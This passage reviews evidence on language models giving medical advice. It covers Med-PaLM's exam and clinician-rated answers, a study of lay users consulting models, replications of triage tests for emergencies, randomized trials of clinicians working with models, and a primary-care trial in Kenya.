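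Singhal and colleagues considered whether PaLM had seen the test questions in pretraining. They cite PaLM's developers, who found that the largest model beat the smallest by similar margins on contaminated and clean versions of test sets. Memorized questions are therefore unlikely to account for most of the largest model's advantage, although this comparison did not cover MedQA itself.

The vote also provided a measure of confidence. When the researchers took 41 of the model's answers to each question and withheld the 45% of questions on which its answers agreed least, its accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%. A system that passed the withheld questions to a doctor would make fewer mistakes, but it would still get more than one in six of its own answers wrong.

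### How clinicians rated the long answers

Singhal and colleagues then gave Flan-PaLM 140 questions without multiple-choice options, of the kind patients ask, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" Nine clinicians rated its answers alongside answers written by other clinicians, without knowing where each came from. Each answer had one rater.

Flan-PaLM's results were poor, so the researchers adapted it with instruction prompt tuning. They left the model's parameters unchanged and trained a short sequence of extra numbers, which the model processes before the prompt as if they were tokens. They used only 40 training examples, with exemplary answers from clinicians, and called the result Med-PaLM.

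| Share of answers (%) | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Leaves out important information | 47.2 | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate material | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6 | 80.3 | 91.1 |

Flan-PaLM scored above 60% on the exam, roughly the pass mark for human candidates, but clinicians considered almost 30% of its answers to patients' questions potentially harmful. Tuning on 40 examples reduced this to the rate for clinicians' own answers. Like demonstrations for trivia questions, 40 examples supply few facts, so Flan-PaLM must already have stored most of the information it needed for the better answers. Before tuning, it was poor at selecting what to include in an answer to a patient.

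Tuning did not reduce incorrect material. The share of answers containing it rose from 16.1% to 18.7%, which is well within the margin of error for 140 answers. The gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians, about 26 answers compared with two, is outside that margin. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM's longer answers left out less but gave it more chances to be wrong. A multiple-choice exam would miss both omissions and incorrect statements of this kind. Each harm rating is one person's estimate, and nobody acted on the advice.

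Exam scores soon rose much further. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) lists 86.5% for Google's next version, Med-PaLM 2. Ratings of written answers have improved too. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* compared answers to written cases from primary care in Kenya. For agreement with medical guidelines, several recent models averaged 4.25 to 4.72 out of 5, while clinicians averaged 2.86. For avoiding harm, the models averaged above 4.25 and clinicians 3.16. On these measures, models have gone from trailing clinicians in some respects to leading them, at least when the written case contains the necessary information.

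### When the patient has to ask

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an ordinary person has to supply that information. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios and asked them to imagine having the problem at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain it and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

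| | Models alone (%) | People using the models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9 | below 34.5 |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3 | below 44.2 |

The control group did no worse on the course of action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Even with the full scenario, the models recommended the wrong course of action in more than 40% of cases, though they nearly always named a relevant condition (first column).

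Correct answers were lost at several points in the conversations. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important details. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 39%. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

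Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, using five demonstrations, as Singhal and colleagues had with PaLM. For some scenarios, models scored above 80% on the matching questions, while fewer than 20% of the participants using them had succeeded. When another language model played the patient in place of the participants, the results were also too favorable.

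These models are now old, and the participants were acting out a scenario instead of describing their own symptoms. A newer model might ask better questions, but users may still struggle to judge its answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. Singhal and colleagues' lay raters noticed that Flan-PaLM's answers were less helpful, so patients may notice large differences but miss smaller ones.

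### Emergencies and the form of the answer

Tests of medical advice can also understate how well a model does. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health service OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service had to judge how urgently the patient needed care in 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. It recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. In some cases involving a dangerous complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

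Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases, each in 16 versions. The test also required a single-letter answer and did not let the model ask questions. They ran the basic versions of the same cases on six recent models, though not on ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, the models recommended too little urgency in 8 of 48 responses to emergency cases, or 17%.

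When the models answered the same emergencies in ordinary prose, the figure rose to 50%. All of those answers told the patient to get care the same day. The graders matched this to "within 24–48 hours" because the only more urgent option was to go to an emergency department now. Many of the answers also told the patient to seek more urgent care if they had some further sign. Prose helped in a separate asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could write freely, but in none of 25 when it had to give a letter.

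The original 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often current models miss emergencies. The replication does not prove that they are safe either, because same-day care may still be too slow for a patient who needs an emergency department. A larger test of newer models, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, used patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

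### Clinicians with a model

Clinicians can supply the right information and judge the answer, so they should benefit more than patients do. In several randomized trials, clinicians or medical students worked through written cases with or without a model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Goh and colleagues, in which all 50 physicians could also use their normal reference sources. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. The scores are percentages, but the three trials measured them differently.

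| Trial | Without a model | With a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 |
| Medical students | 32.4 | 77.5 | not given |

The model made no clear difference in the first trial and a large one in the other two. The kidney specialists' control group had no other reference sources, which probably made the model's contribution look larger. Students also have more to gain than experienced doctors do. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a further trial, which tested decisions about treatment instead of diagnosis. GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

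In both trials that tested the model alone, it did better than the doctors who were using it. Bentegeac and colleagues show that this was because doctors often rejected correct suggestions. In 178 responses, the participant's first diagnosis was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the participant accepted the correction in only 85 of them. Participants changed only one of 69 correct diagnoses to a wrong one after GPT-5 made a wrong suggestion. These doctors would have scored higher if they had trusted the model more.

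Written cases are easier than real patients because someone has already selected the relevant facts, but models have also done well on records from actual care. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which a model outperformed doctors. When one patient's symptoms worsened after treatment for a blood clot in the lungs, the doctors suspected that the medication had failed. The model correctly identified the patient's history of lupus as the likely cause. However, Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

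### A trial with real patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured what happened to patients. The trial took place in 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a language model that read their notes and commented automatically. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

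Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits gave higher ratings to the work of officers who had the model. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high for these officers. The groups did not clearly differ on the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate was of fewer failures with the model, with a plausible range from 13 fewer per 1,000 patients to one more. Most patients in both groups recovered, which left little room for improvement.

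The researchers found no harm attributable to the model. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged the advice safe or mostly safe in 92% of cases and unsafe to some degree in 4%. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, and the experts considered 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. The benefit might therefore have been larger if the officers had used the same advice better. Hospitalizations and deaths were too rare for a meaningful comparison, and the researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.
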